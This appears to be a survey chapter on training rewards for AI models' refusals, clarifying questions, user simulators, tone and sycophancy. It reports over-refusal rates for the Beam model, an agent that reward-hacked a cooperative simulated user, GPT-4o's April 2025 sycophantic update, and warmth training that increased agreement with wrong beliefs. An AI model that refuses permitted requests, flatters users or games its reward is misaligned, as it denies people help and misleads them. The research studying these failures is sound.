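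*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its method changes what a refusal contains but not whether the model refuses.

### Helpfulness and safety in MAI-Thinking-1

The safety data for Microsoft AI's helpfulness and safety specialist contained harmful prompts, which the specialist should fully or partly refuse, and borderline prompts, which touch on a sensitive subject but which it should answer. Some borderline prompts came from ordinary data that the team's safety review had marked "do not refuse".

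Safety judges gave each response three scores. The first measured compliance with the safety policy and controlled the gate. The second measured how closely the response's level of engagement with the request matched the target for that prompt, so unnecessary refusals and excessive help both lowered it. The third measured style, such as whether a reply about self-harm acknowledged the user's difficulty without moralising.

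A reward model trained only on human preferences also scored the responses that passed the gate. It read several responses together, which helped it score them on a consistent scale but made its scores for the later ones noisier. The team therefore ran it once per response, rotating the order so that each came first once, and kept only the first response's score from each run. The reward was the probability the model assigned to the top mark of 5. Other judges graded general style as 0, 1 or 2. The team found these coarse grades harder for a policy to exploit than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt.

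In the company's own tests, MAI-Thinking-1 balanced safety and helpfulness better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight harm categories. It scored the same as Sonnet on two public honesty tests, LongFact and TruthfulQA. These comparisons are with another company's model, so they don't show how much any one reward contributed.

### Counting both kinds of error

Reflection trained Beam's refusals with a pass-or-fail reward. The model passed if it answered a harmless request, or if it refused a harmful one or redirected the user to something safe. The judge received the context it needed, such as earlier turns or the real aim behind a jailbreak. The training set contained five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would have passed five-sixths of the tasks.

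This imbalance may help explain why, during reinforcement learning, the rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Merging with the agentic specialist then lowered the first rate by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. In an earlier comparison with the same data and recipe, a specialist with 501 billion parameters made 48.7% fewer unnecessary refusals than one with 100 billion, but handled harmful requests slightly worse. A larger model may be better at telling a sensitive question from a dangerous one.

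In Reflection's own evaluation, the released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The evaluation uses 1,500 human-written conversations across 15 categories of harm, and about half of them are adversarial. Both percentages are averages, and results differed greatly between clear and unclear cases.

| Request | Wanted response | Share of responses |
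|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but permissible | Answer | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with unclear or innocent-looking intent | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

Beam therefore failed to answer nearly three in ten permissible requests on sensitive subjects, and it still attempted about one in six disguised harmful requests. The test counts a general answer to a harmful request as a failure even when it withholds the dangerous details, although the *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that such an answer may be safe. OpenAI's safe-completion reward would often favour that kind of answer, so a model trained with it could score worse on this test without being more dangerous.

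Beam's caution seems confined to sensitive subjects. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, it refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, rates similar to those of other open-weight models. Some of the prompts were probably harmful, so the rate of unnecessary refusals in everyday use should be lower.

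## Deciding when to ask, act or wait over several turns

An assistant that asks a question before starting work delivers nothing in that turn. The benefit comes later, when the user has answered and the assistant does the work correctly. Developers therefore have to score whole conversations to reward good questions. Few people would hold thousands of conversations with an unfinished model, so another language model usually simulates the user.

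### Why a question scores badly on its own

If a rater compares an assistant's question, such as "Should I merge the duplicates or delete them?", with a finished spreadsheet, the spreadsheet looks more helpful, even if the assistant guessed wrong about what the user wanted. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants often assume one reading of an ambiguous request.

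*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of scoring two responses to a programmer who wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One response immediately gave a function that also removed punctuation and common words, which the programmer had not asked for. The other asked what the programmer needed. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first response, which looked more complete. A check of the code gave both responses zero, because the first response's function was wrong and the second contained no code. When the researchers continued each conversation with a simulated user and rated the outcome, the response that asked a question scored much higher.

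### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking if the expected gain is greater than the cost to the user:

(p_ask − p_guess) · (V + L) > c

Here p_guess is the chance of a correct result without asking, and p_ask is the chance after the user has answered. V is the value of a correct result, L is the damage from a wrong one, and c is the burden of reading and answering the question.

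Suppose a correctly cleaned spreadsheet saves the user 30 minutes, a wrong one takes 20 minutes to repair, and answering a question takes two minutes. If asking raises the chance of success from 70% to 90%, it gains 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the request is clear enough that a guess succeeds 88% of the time, asking gains only one minute, less than the time needed to answer, so the assistant should start work. If the user has left for the day, the assistant should start work even in the first case, because waiting until morning could take far more time than the ten minutes gained by asking.

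These numbers are all uncertain when the assistant has to choose. As with abstention, it can learn the rule without calculating anything, as long as the reward depends on the final result and includes a penalty for asking.

### From a hidden goal to a scored conversation

Training starts with a detailed request, such as "merge customers who share an email address, keep the newest entry and put phone numbers in international format". A language model shortens it to "clean up this spreadsheet". The policy receives only the short version, while the simulator's prompt contains the full one. In one set of software tasks, shortening cut the average request from 194 words to 11.

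The policy then replies, uses its tools or asks a question, and the simulator writes the user's next message. When the conversation ends, a program or judge compares the result with the hidden goal, and the developer can subtract a penalty for the user's time.

The remaining problem is how to divide this one score among the turns. GRPO credits every token equally, so a mistake in the twelfth turn also lowers the credit for a good question in the second. These errors tend to average out over many rollouts, but learning is slow. Researchers have instead tried simulating what would follow each reply, or having a judge divide up the credit after the conversation.

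### Labelling a question by the user's next turn

Zhang, Knox and Choi judged clarifying questions by the answers they led to one exchange later. They used factual questions that different people had answered differently, and simulated a separate user seeking each answer. For every question, the policy proposed six clarifying questions, and another model gave a direct answer. Each simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and a model then answered the original question. The researchers ranked the clarifying questions and the direct answer by the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. They then trained the policy on these rankings with DPO.

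The table gives F1 scores, which measure how well the final answers matched those the users wanted. The reward model used for comparison was trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained with the single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
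| Always asks, trained on the outcome of the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The models clearly learned to ask better questions by looking ahead, but they learned less about when to ask. The Llama 2 model's decisions about whether to ask matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. A separate classifier trained to decide when to ask reached 59.0%, although using it made the final answers slightly worse.

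Part of the gain may also come from hints in the simulator's replies. On questions with only one accepted answer, Llama 3 scored 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first. These questions had no ambiguity to resolve, but the simulator's prompt contained the right answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but other replies could still have narrowed the possibilities.

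### CollabLLM: simulating several turns ahead

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer conversations. Their multiturn-aware reward for a reply m is

MR(m) = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated future)

where R scores the complete conversation. Suppose a policy asks about duplicates and three simulated continuations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The question's reward is 0.63. If three continuations after a guess score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the guess gets 0.4, and training favours the question.

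The reward R adds a score for the finished task to a judge's score for how interactive the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text the user has to read and write. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and the computation required, and rewards based only on the immediate reply did worse.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the original model, both as it was and with a prompt telling it to ask questions.

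| Measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding, pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Document editing, interactivity according to a judge | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Mathematics, tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative. The table shows absolute gains of two to four points over the prompted model, from low starting levels. Interactivity rose much more, but it was also part of the training reward.

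A better test of judgment used a version of the model trained only on coding conversations. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions about a text, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, where none was needed, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model had learned to recognise ambiguity as well as to ask more often.

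Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a creative piece with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model. People using CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those using the original model and 15.6% less than those using the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. About 57% of CollabLLM's users gave their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39% for the original model. However, everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, which may favour an assistant that has more questions to ask. Some people also complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

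### Dividing the credit afterwards

*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) assigns credit to each utterance in hindsight. Its models play characters with private goals in scenes such as a negotiation. After a conversation, GPT-4o scores how far a character achieved its goal and rates each utterance's contribution from 0 to 1. The utterance's reward is the product of the two numbers. If the goal score is 8 out of 10, an utterance rated 0.5 earns 4.

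The judge scores the utterances the same way for building the relationship and for gaining knowledge. The researchers rescaled the three rewards to a common range and averaged them. They then trained a reward model to predict each utterance's average from the conversation up to that point, and used this model to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, one utterance at a time.

Before reinforcement learning, the policy had a goal score of 6.76 on the hardest scenes. The table shows its score after training with different ways of assigning credit.

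| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| The full score of the conversation | 5.61 |
| The full score for one chosen utterance, nothing for the others | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the conversation's score | 6.74 |
| A separately judged contribution, goal only | 7.21 |
| A separately judged contribution, averaged over three dimensions | 7.81 |

Giving every utterance the same score made the policy worse than it was before training. The policy also scored lower, 6.69 instead of 7.81, when the judge rated each utterance without seeing what followed.

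Yu and colleagues found similar gains with five different judges and five different conversation partners, which they take as evidence against reward hacking. Human evaluators scored the policy trained on three dimensions only 0.09 higher than the one trained only on goals (5.89 against 5.80), whereas GPT-4o scored it 0.60 higher. The evidence for assigning credit to each utterance is therefore stronger than the evidence for adding dimensions. A high goal score also doesn't always mean good behaviour, since a misleading claim can help a character win a negotiation.

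### Paying for the task, the questions and the user's preferences

CollabLLM's reward charges for every word alike, although some questions are much harder to answer than others. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, charge for effort instead. Their method, PPP, adds three rewards:

R = R_task + R_questions + R_preferences

The user simulator sorts each question by how much effort it takes to answer. A low-effort question asks for something in the user's original, detailed request. A medium-effort question requires the user to think, after which they say they don't know. A high-effort question requires the user to read documentation or inspect code. The policy receives a reward of 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and a penalty of 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one.

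The third reward depends on whether the agent asks questions the way the simulated user prefers, for example one at a time, only at the start, or only after trying to solve the problem alone. Following the preference earns 0.05, and breaking it carries a penalty. Training used twelve preferences. The researchers kept another eight for testing, some of them deliberately odd, such as writing questions entirely in capital letters.

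They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, with GPT-5-Nano simulating the user. The table covers software tasks in which the agent must find the functions responsible for a vaguely described bug.

| Model | Finding the functions (F1) | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
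| Task and questions | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |

Training with the task reward alone improved the agent's work as much as training with all three rewards, but the agent's treatment of the user got worse. Adding the other two rewards corrected this with almost no loss in task performance, although there was a slight trade-off between those two.

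Penalties also led the agent to ask fewer but better questions. In preliminary runs without them, it asked 4.65 questions per session, of which 51% were good. With penalties it asked 0.81, of which 90% were good, and the small bonus raised these figures to 1.10 and 93%. After full training, the agent asked at least one question in every session that began with a vague request, up from half, but still rarely asked when the request was precise.

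The policy had learned only to locate functions, but it also got better at repairing vaguely described bugs. Its success rate on 100 of these bugs rose from 29% to about 36%. With full descriptions, the rate fell from 56% to 53%, a difference of about three tasks.

Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on 300 tasks. The participants gave PPP an average score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. PPP asked questions in 98% of sessions, and in 79% the participants found the number of questions about right. It fixed the problem about as often as the original model (71% against 70%), so participants seem to have rated it higher because the interaction was better. PPP also asked more high-effort questions than either of the other models, although the reward was supposed to prevent this. Some participants said it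 kept asking for details they couldn't supply.

### When the simulated user is too helpful

An agent can learn bad habits from a simulated user that is too cooperative. In experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent learned that asking "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" made the simulated user reveal the next part of its hidden goal, and the agent soon asked little else. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training.

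Other projects build similar restrictions into the simulator. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user has one intended meaning and dismisses any question that it can't answer from that meaning. *IntentRL* (2026) trains agents to find out what a user wants before a long research task. Its simulator checks each question for relevance and repetition, and allows up to nine rounds.

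A weak user simulator can also make a good question look useless. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the simulated user's reply helps a fixed reference model, so a good question can receive little reward if the reply contradicts the user's hidden intention. The researchers checked eight ambiguous cases by hand. A simulator with 7 billion parameters gave replies consistent with the intention in all eight, while one with 3 billion did so in only one. Policies trained with the smaller simulator missed more of the requests that needed clarification.

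Reflection used simulated users on a larger scale for Beam. Of its general tool-use tasks, 59% had several user messages, with the user played by either a scripted persona or a language model that disclosed details when asked. These conversations, in settings such as customer service, averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. A conversation earned a reward only if the result met every criterion. Reflection also removed tasks in which the simulated user could give away the expected answer.

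According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this training also made the model ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, where users weren't withholding anything. Reflection therefore added its two graders for padding and withheld answers, which penalise needless follow-up questions and requests for clarification in place of an answer. The penalties reduced both. OpenAI also measures unnecessary clarification in its work on beneficial traits. A policy trained mostly with users who withhold information may learn to treat every user as if they were doing so, so the training mixture should also include requests that need no clarification.

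### Do simulated users behave like people?

The main objection to this training is that a language model is a poor substitute for a real user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 451 people and 31 simulators. The people and the simulators played airline or shop customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, and dealt with the same agent.

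| Share of user messages | GPT-4o as the user | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Changing approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The simulators also gave more information at the start and complained less than people did. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The best simulator scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human users, which combines behaviour, success rates and ratings. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small test, telling a simulator to behave more like the people in the study lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

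The automatic reward was also a poor measure of what users thought. Users judged 71% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. These users were playing a role, so real customers could behave differently again. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks, so the problem isn't limited to customer service.

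*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on τ-bench. The agent succeeded on 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks when three leading models played the user, and on 63.6% when people did. But this agent was GPT-5.5, and Zhou and colleagues had obtained the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from that earlier study, the stronger agent explains part of the gap.

Phan and colleagues trained a user simulator on human conversations, including some in which people had recorded why they sent each message. They also taught it 13 awkward habits, such as gradually changing the requirements or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator were tested with nine unfamiliar simulators, and with all nine they did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This suggests that training with realistic users teaches agents more general skills, but the test did not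 include human users.

A policy could also adapt to one simulator's quirks. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports an exploratory test of two policies trained with different simulators. After four rounds of training, each policy did better with its own simulator. The advantage was gone after eight rounds, and the researchers do not treat it as stable because they had only one run per policy.

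The objection is therefore stronger against success rates measured with simulators than against training with them. CollabLLM and PPP learned to ask questions by training with simulated users, and people preferred both to the models they started from. What the models learned about the burden of answering questions transferred less well to real users, as PPP's high-effort questions show. A developer can use simulators to teach a model to ask useful questions, but needs real users to find out how many questions people will tolerate.

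### Acting without a request

That cost matters even more when nobody has asked for anything. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (Tao An, 2026) surveys research on assistants that are always on, such as those in smart glasses. An's rule has the same form as the one for questions: an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost of interrupting. Research on interruptions between 1999 and 2017 measured that cost carefully but had no assistant that could do much, while recent research has capable assistants but only fragments of a theory of cost.

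An argues that reinforcement learning for unprompted action lacks a shared, validated reward. Mobile health apps have one, since an app can decide at random whether to suggest a walk at a given moment and then count the user's steps over the next half hour. A general assistant has no equivalent measure because the benefits of a useful interruption vary so much, from saving a meeting to preventing a fall or reminding someone to buy milk.

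Developers have still trained some forms of initiative. Reflection's raters scored Beam's proactivity, but they did so by judging written replies and were not interrupted themselves. PPP penalises questions but not unrequested changes. Some of its users complained that it added options and changed behaviour they hadn't asked it to touch, like the assistant that fixes a second bug while repairing the first.

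Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* (2026) describes a model that can act at almost any moment. An ordinary assistant takes in nothing new while it writes and does nothing while the user is speaking. The new model, which the company trained from scratch, takes in audio, video and text continuously and works in very short turns. It can interject before the user has finished, react to something it sees, translate live while the user is talking, and keep track of elapsed time.

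A model that can speak at any time is constantly deciding whether to stay silent, so if it even slightly underestimates how disruptive an interruption is, it could make many unwanted remarks in a day. Demonstrations can show that a warning came at the right time, but not how many needless warnings a person would accept to get a useful one. A developer could measure this by randomising interruptions, as some health apps do, but would first need an outcome that users agree is worth being interrupted for.

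## Tone, length and agreement with the user

A good question from the assistant eventually leads to a better finished task, which a program or judge can check. A pleasant tone or a short answer seldom does, so developers reward these qualities using ratings of the reply itself, either from people or from a judge that predicts people's ratings. People may rate a reply highly because it helped them, but also because it is long or agrees with them.

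### Beam's conversational training

Reflection trained Beam for open-ended conversation using public prompts that asked for general knowledge or advice, keeping only the user's first message from each conversation. The generative reward model scored each reply against a fixed anchor answer.

Stronger anchors made high rewards harder to earn. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, rewards started near their maximum when the anchors were weak, and reached the maximum by the end of training when mid-sized models had written the anchors. GRPO learns little from a group in which every reply wins, so the team switched to stronger anchors. The team also checked that each anchor was accurate and current, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no model had written an accurate, current answer.

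The separate evaluation judge compared Beam's replies to 455 prompts with those of six other models. The team converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a scale from chess, and set GLM-5.2 at 1,000. Beam scored about 1,044, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 56% against GLM-5.2. Human raters chose Beam over GLM-5.2 about as often.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this. Improvements to the SFT stage had already raised the win rate against GLM-5.2 from 24% to 37%, a gain of about 100 rating points. A 37% win rate corresponds to a rating of about 910, so reinforcement learning and merging together added roughly another 135 points.

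The team also rewrote the reasoning in its SFT examples of longer chats to be more concise and less formulaic. This didn't change the rating at the start of reinforcement learning, but to the team's surprise, the rating then rose much faster under the same recipe. This may be because less formulaic reasoning leads to more varied replies, which give GRPO more differences to learn from.

The team's first reinforcement learning recipe collapsed. They then tried a version with stronger judges and anchors but without fixes for the tricks the policy had learned, and its ratings levelled off early. The final recipe included those fixes and succeeded, so they probably mattered a good deal.

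### Templates, formatting and length

Beam tended to force its replies into templates and add unnecessary markdown, such as headings and bold text. The team penalised such replies and also filtered them out of the SFT data. Reflection's equation for the spread of behaviours suggests both remedies. Suppose the reward model scores replies with needless headings 0.05 higher than plain ones. A penalty of 0.08 turns that advantage into a disadvantage of 0.03, and the habit should die out. Filtering makes the habit rarer at the start, which slows its growth but doesn't reverse it.

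The reward model also preferred long replies. In outline, the corrected reward was

R = v · f_padding · f_withheld − λ · length − cost of reasoning

where v is the verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the penalty for length. Each factor f comes from one of the two graders described earlier, and lowers the reward if the grader flags padding or a withheld answer.

Suppose four replies of 200, 300, 400 and 500 words get the same verdict, no flags and the same penalty for reasoning, and the length penalty λ is 0.0001 per word. Their rewards differ by at most 0.03, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the shortest reply gets an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34. A length penalty ten times as large would give the same advantages. When the verdicts differ, a penalty this small has little effect on the advantages.

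A length penalty has the most influence when the reward model rates two replies as equal in quality, which is likely to happen often with only five possible verdicts. If the reward model fails to detect a missing caveat, training will favour the shorter reply that omits it. Reflection's grader for withheld answers checks for unwarranted refusals and for questions asked in place of an answer, so it may not catch a missing caveat.

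Whether brevity reduces accuracy or completeness depends on the task. In NVIDIA's mathematics experiments, described earlier, a reward for short solutions lowered accuracy. For conversation, the available human evaluations compare complete models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists "concise without being incomplete" among the aims of the model's post-training. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their criteria included level of detail, clarity and respect for the user's time. Neither this result nor Beam's win rate shows how the same model would have scored without its rewards for style.

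### A style reward that spread

Rewards for style can also change behaviour outside the setting they were meant for. ChatGPT once offered a "Nerdy" personality, and one of the rewards used to train it happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which is nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.

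The remaining third came from other modes, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to them. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. A habit may therefore persist after its reward is removed if examples of it have already entered the training data.

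### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the update had a serious side effect: the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

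OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse.

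New signals that are harmless individually can together change which reply scores higher. In an invented example, a user wants better wording for a business plan that uses the wrong tax rate. One reply corrects the rate and another praises the plan. On the main signal, the correction scores 0.8 and the praise 0.6. On each of three new signals, the correction scores 0.5 and the praise 0.9. Each new signal takes 15% of the total weight from the main signal. The correction still scores higher overall with one or two of the new signals, but with all three the praise scores 0.735 and the correction 0.665.

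| New signals added | Weight of the main signal | Reward for correcting | Reward for praising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| One | 85% | 0.755 | 0.645 |
| Two | 70% | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| Three | 55% | 0.665 | 0.735 |

If a developer tests each signal separately, the correction still scores higher than the praise. With all three signals together, training favours praise, even though the main signal rewards the same thing as before. GRPO rescales the total reward within each group, so it can have this effect even if the main signal keeps its nominal weight. The example covers only part of what happened, because the real update also changed data and memory. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment.

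The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the reactions that the new reward had trained the model to produce. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

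Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a release, even if user tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update. It also planned to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback. This last change addresses the reward itself, while the others mainly help OpenAI notice problems before release.

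### Training models to be warmer

GPT-4o's update changed many things at once. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) isolated warmth. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o make the 3,667 responses warmer without changing their meaning. They then used SFT to train five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the results. Human raters found the trained models warmer.

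All five then made more mistakes. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages. The researchers also added statements to the questions, such as that the user was sad or believed a wrong answer.

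| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests would have missed the problem. Warm replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), and longer replies contained slightly fewer errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

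The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. This suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the extra errors. It also shows that a model can learn a terse style without becoming less accurate, at least on questions with a definite answer.

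### Is warmth to blame?

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this. They built a larger dataset of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on three versions of it. The first version kept ChatGPT's original responses, the second made them all warm, and the third adapted their tone to the subject. The table averages the results for the three models.

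| Test | Before training | Original tone | Warm | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 46% | 55% | 70% |
| Empathy in counselling (CounselBench) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Training on the original responses lowered accuracy as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training data, which were long chats, and the tests, which were single factual questions.

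Model size may explain much of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on models with at least 32 billion parameters, and their only 8-billion-parameter model was the one that lost general knowledge. Small models may therefore suffer from almost any fine-tuning on this material. The reply is also a weak test of sycophancy, because its three models resisted agreeing with the user in only 4–6% of cases before training and so had little room to get worse.

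A second experiment in the reply gives some support to the original finding. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 prompts that resembled the tests and had GPT-4o answer them in two ways. One set of answers was always warm. The other varied in tone: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine, and warm only for emotional support. Training on either set did much less damage overall than training on the ChatGPT conversations. But average honesty under pressure was 35% after training on the warm answers and 52% after training on the varied ones, and all three models did worse with the warm answers. The firm answers may have differed in content as well as tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of warmth.

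Prompting for warmth showed a similar pattern. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%, while asking for warmth only when the user was emotional produced the model's best trivia score. The instruction to be warm in every reply halved Llama-3.1-8B's medical reasoning score but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt encouraged it to reason.

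Emotion in the user's message had mixed effects too. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to the questions, honesty improved in all six models they tested, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The untrained Llama model's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering.

These experiments all used SFT or prompts, but the reply also includes a small test with reinforcement learning, in which the reward for Qwen2.5-7B combined empathy with terms for length and quality. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell, and the model agreed with users slightly more often. Because this was one run with one model, it shows that the trade-off can occur under reinforcement learning, but not how large it usually is. Both groups propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

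### Separating warmth from agreement

Such a combined reward would need a scorer that can tell kindness from flattery, as people seem able to do. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, a 2026 study of responses that ranged from critical to extremely flattering, participants found the critical ones least warm, but perceived warmth mostly fell again once responses became sycophantic. Only in advice about conflicts in personal relationships did it partly recover for the most flattering responses. More agreement therefore may not always make an assistant seem kinder.

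Automatic scorers can confuse warmth with sycophancy. For *FIGS* (2026), a language model wrote pairs of replies to 50 requests for advice or support. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported and the other simply agreed with the user. A scorer that measures sycophancy should be able to tell them apart. The paper also gives examples of warm replies that its own judge did not consider sycophantic but that were flagged by the scorer from ELEPHANT, an existing sycophancy test. If a developer penalised the replies that such a scorer flagged, the assistant could raise its reward by becoming colder while still agreeing with users.

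### Good messages and weak conversations

Beam's conversational reward scored only replies to a user's first message, so it couldn't detect an assistant that repeats itself or forgets what the user said earlier. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) scored both individual replies and whole conversations in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*. They trained models to chat like people in Chinese private messages, each playing a character with a personality, a relationship to the other person and a memory of earlier chats. The models also decided how long to wait before sending a message and when to stop.

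A judge scored every message on five dimensions, such as natural wording and brevity, and the whole conversation on another five, such as keeping facts straight and responding to emotion. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on 16,436 examples, then reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward weighted 70% to single messages and 30% to the whole conversation.

| Model | Single messages | Whole conversation | Keeping facts straight | Conversations passing every check |
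|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.863 | 0.622 | 0.200 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SFT | 0.966 | 0.871 | 0.696 | 13% |
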